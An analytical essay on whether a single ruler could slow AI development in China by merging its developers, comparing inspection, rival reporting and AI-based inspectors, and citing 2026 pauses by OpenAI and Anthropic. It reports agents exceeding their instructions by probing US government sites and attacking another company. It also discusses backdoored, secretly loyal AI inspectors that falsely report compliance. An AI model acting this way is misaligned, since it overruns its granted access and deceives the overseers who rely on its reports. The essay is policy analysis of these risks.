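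China's AI planning has become more centralised. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) describes AGI as a top priority of the Party's technology planners and points to a state-backed institute in Beijing that has pursued it since 2020. The institute works alongside the private developers and hasn't absorbed them. *China's AI takes off* (2026) lists the China Computing Net among the country's large infrastructure projects, but companies can share a network of data centres and remain rivals.

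Beijing has merged companies to stop them from competing with each other. In 2015 it combined its two big train makers, which had been underbidding each other for foreign contracts, into CRRC. The state already owned both, but merging the AI developers would mean taking ByteDance from its founder and foreign investors, and DeepSeek from Liang Wenfeng.

The months before a merger could also be dangerous. Whichever company looked strongest would probably lead the new project, as DeepCent does in the scenario, and the others would lose their independence. If the companies expected a merger, each would have a reason to rush out its best model before it happened.

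### What a ruler would gain

A merged project would have one management, which could stop work quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI can do this because it controls its own computing jobs. An order from Beijing to eight companies would take far longer to carry out, and each could find its own reason to delay.

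Inspectors would also have only one organization to cover. If Beijing had 40 people who understood frontier models well enough to inspect them, it could send all 40 to a merged project instead of five to each of eight companies. Without domestic competitors, the project's developers would have one less reason to cut corners. They also wouldn't need to publish model weights to win customers, so fewer models would spread beyond the project's control.

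Rival teams sometimes do dangerous work that a single team would have skipped. In 1962 the Soviet Union's two nuclear weapons institutes each wanted to test a powerful bomb, though the designs were similar. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who recalled the dispute in his *Memoirs*, thought one test was enough and that fallout from the other would kill people for nothing. He appealed to the minister in charge and then to Khrushchev, but both tests went ahead.

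### What he would lose

Merging the projects would bring the most dangerous models closer. If eight companies had 10,000 suitable chips each, the merged project would have 80,000 and could attempt a training run eight times as large as any one company could. A ruler who merged them out of caution would have to leave most of that capacity unused, or find harmless work for it, while his advisers told him that the Americans were using theirs.

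The head of the project would also know far more than the ruler. Lavrenty Beria ran the Soviet atomic project for Stalin and kept control of it after Stalin's death in March 1953. His colleagues arrested him that June and, at a Central Committee meeting in July, accused him of deciding to test the country's first hydrogen bomb without telling the government. They were looking for charges against him and may have exaggerated, but the accusation was plausible because the project's staff reported to Beria and few other leaders knew much about their work.

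Control of the bomb didn't save Beria, because he couldn't use it without officers and airmen who answered to other people. The head of an AI project might need fewer people. If his systems ran the ruler's communications and guarded the state's military networks, dismissing him could be risky.

The people who run a project built to make progress will also argue for more of it. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, the directors of the two American weapons laboratories, told him that the weapons might become unreliable without testing. Carter retreated from the plan, and Agnew later claimed that he and Batzel had changed the president's mind, although the military chiefs also opposed the ban. Carter couldn't easily check what the directors told him, and a ruler would have the same difficulty with the head of a national AI project.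 In *AI 2027*, the people who decide whether to slow the leading American project are company leaders and defence officials who would lose power if it slowed.

The two laboratories in Carter's case competed to design warheads, so keeping several developers doesn't guarantee that one of them will speak up for restraint. But it does let a ruler compare what they tell him. The economist Andrei Shleifer showed in 1985 how a regulator can use similar companies as yardsticks for each other. If the price a company may charge depends on other companies' costs, it gains nothing by exaggerating its own. Suppose the head of a merged project tells Xi that a thorough safety test would take nine months and cripple the programme. Xi would have little to compare that estimate with. If there were several developers, he might find that two others had done the same test in three months. Shleifer's method fails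 if the companies agree on what to tell the regulator, and AI developers might all want to exaggerate how much safety work would set them back.

### Would rivals inform on each other?

Suppose each of seven companies has a 10% chance of learning that the eighth is training a forbidden model, perhaps from a new employee or a shared supplier. If their chances are independent, at least one finds out with probability 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. In the earlier compliance model, that would deter a company with a prize of 100 but not one with a prize of 300. Merging the companies would eliminate this source of detection.

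The rivals also have to be willing to report what they learn. A company that is itself breaking the order may keep quiet, because inspectors who visit one developer might go on to the next. If four of the seven are cheating and say nothing, the chance of a report falls to about 27%. Rivalry therefore helps the ruler less as disobedience becomes more common.

Companies might also denounce rivals that had done nothing wrong. A developer could lose its lead during a month of inspections, so its competitors would gain even from a false report. Soviet officials had trouble judging Glushko's warning about the N1's engines, which was accurate but self-interested. Beijing would need its own testers to check such reports before acting on them.

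Employees of a merged project could still report it, but at greater risk. A researcher who exposes his employer today can look for work at another Chinese developer. After a merger there would be no other frontier developer in the country, and the travel rules might stop him from leaving.

A ruler could avoid some of these drawbacks by pooling the chips but keeping the companies separate. One state body would own the largest data centres and rent them out, so every large training run would need its approval, and the companies would still have reasons to watch each other. The China Computing Net might one day make this easier. But small experiments could still run elsewhere, and a body funded by rent would have a financial incentive to keep its data centres full.

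### Could AI enforce the order instead?

A ruler might hope to do without unreliable inspectors. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, starts by noting that even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power. They need soldiers and civil servants, and if enough of these people refuse orders, they can stop a ruler. AI that surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks could do much of their work, and it might not refuse.

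The paper describes several dangers. Leaders could staff an institution with AI loyal to them, the people who build a system could secretly make it loyal to themselves, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for its own use.

The same abilities would suit an inspector of AI companies. An automated inspector could read every log in a data centre, day and night, and would have no career to advance and no relatives at the company. In Tirole's model, collusion depends on the company having something to offer the supervisor, and it might have nothing to offer a properly built AI.

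Developers already monitor their own work in a similar way. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At that rate, monitoring a job that uses 10,000 chips would take the equivalent of about 2,000 more, and a government could provide that for the riskiest research.

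But the ruler would depend less on thousands of officials, who would find it hard to conspire, and more on the perhaps few dozen engineers who build the inspector and write its instructions, and who already work together. If they secretly made the inspector loyal to themselves, it could report that a forbidden training run was permitted and warn them whenever the ruler became suspicious. He would need independent experts to check for such tampering, but a merged project would employ most of the country's experts.

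Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that governments avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. An autocrat could follow the same advice for selfish reasons, though he would then be relying on rivalry again. If two developers built separate inspectors, each system could check the other's reports, and anyone who wanted to deceive him would have to corrupt both.

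The AI systems might also disobey everyone. In September 2026 OpenAI was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching American government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in one case they took freely available material about the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The harm was small, but an AI inspector with access to every data centre in China could do far more. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought paper argued that anyone who used AI to take power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time.

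A ruler who wants to slow AI also faces a timing problem. AI good enough to replace his officials is close to the technology he is trying to hold back, so he would have to let somebody build it first. Existing models could help with narrower jobs, such as searching electricity records for unusual patterns that might reveal a violation, but he would still need people to enter the building and stop the work.

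If AI did give the ruler reliable obedience, he could enforce either a slowdown or a race, and he would have a strong personal reason to keep improving the systems that protected him.

### Two companies that slowed themselves down

The United States has several independent frontier developers and has not ordered them to slow down. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the country would not be "putting on brakes", but two of the leading companies slowed parts of their work.

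| Company | When | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced in August 2026 | Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks; its largest training run |
| OpenAI | Announced in late September 2026 | Training of its most capable models |
| OpenAI | Announced on 28 September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | The start of training for its next frontier model |

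OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic said that no particular incident caused its delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it moved more than 100 technical employees from pushing the frontier to projects such as alignment (making AI act as people intend). It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026).

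So a developer can choose to slow down even if it expects to lose ground to rivals that keep going. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster. A little caution may cost a company less than the racing argument assumes.

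Lawmakers and experts were pressing both companies, and the rest of the industry, to slow down, partly because of incidents that outsiders could see. One of OpenAI's earlier halts followed a cyberattack by its agents on another company, Hugging Face. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into an Education Department website, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. In a country with many independent organisations, victims and outside evaluators can reveal what a developer might prefer to keep quiet. Few people would be able or willing to do the same with a merged Chinese project.

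The pauses did much less to slow the frontier as a whole. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that "neither is stopping".

Anthropic's later delay is also small compared with its recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, but even if it had stopped all its work for six weeks and otherwise kept up that speed, it would still have made nearly 1.8 times as much progress over the year as at the old pace. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, a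 competitor that kept working could benefit from it.

These pauses also don't show how a company would respond to an order it disagreed with. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and when to start again, and no inspector had to find out whether they were secretly continuing. A Chinese developer ordered to abandon a model it considered safe would not be choosing the terms itself, and someone would have to check that it had stopped.

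Both companies want someone to make their rivals slow down as well. In September Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that competitors might find it hard to agree. By late November OpenAI was proposing shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company didn't say who would check that developers complied or what would happen to one that didn't. Amodei has gone further and wants mandatory testing, with the power to block training when safety falls behind.

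These requests support part of the single-ruler argument, because a government with authority over every developer could provide the assurance that the companies can't give each other. But they don't require a merger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks for common limits but defends competition, partly because it says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an obvious interest in staying independent, but its own pauses provide some support for this argument. It stopped training in September although President Trump wanted the country to press ahead. If Trump had controlled the only American project, its researchers would have needed his permission to stop.
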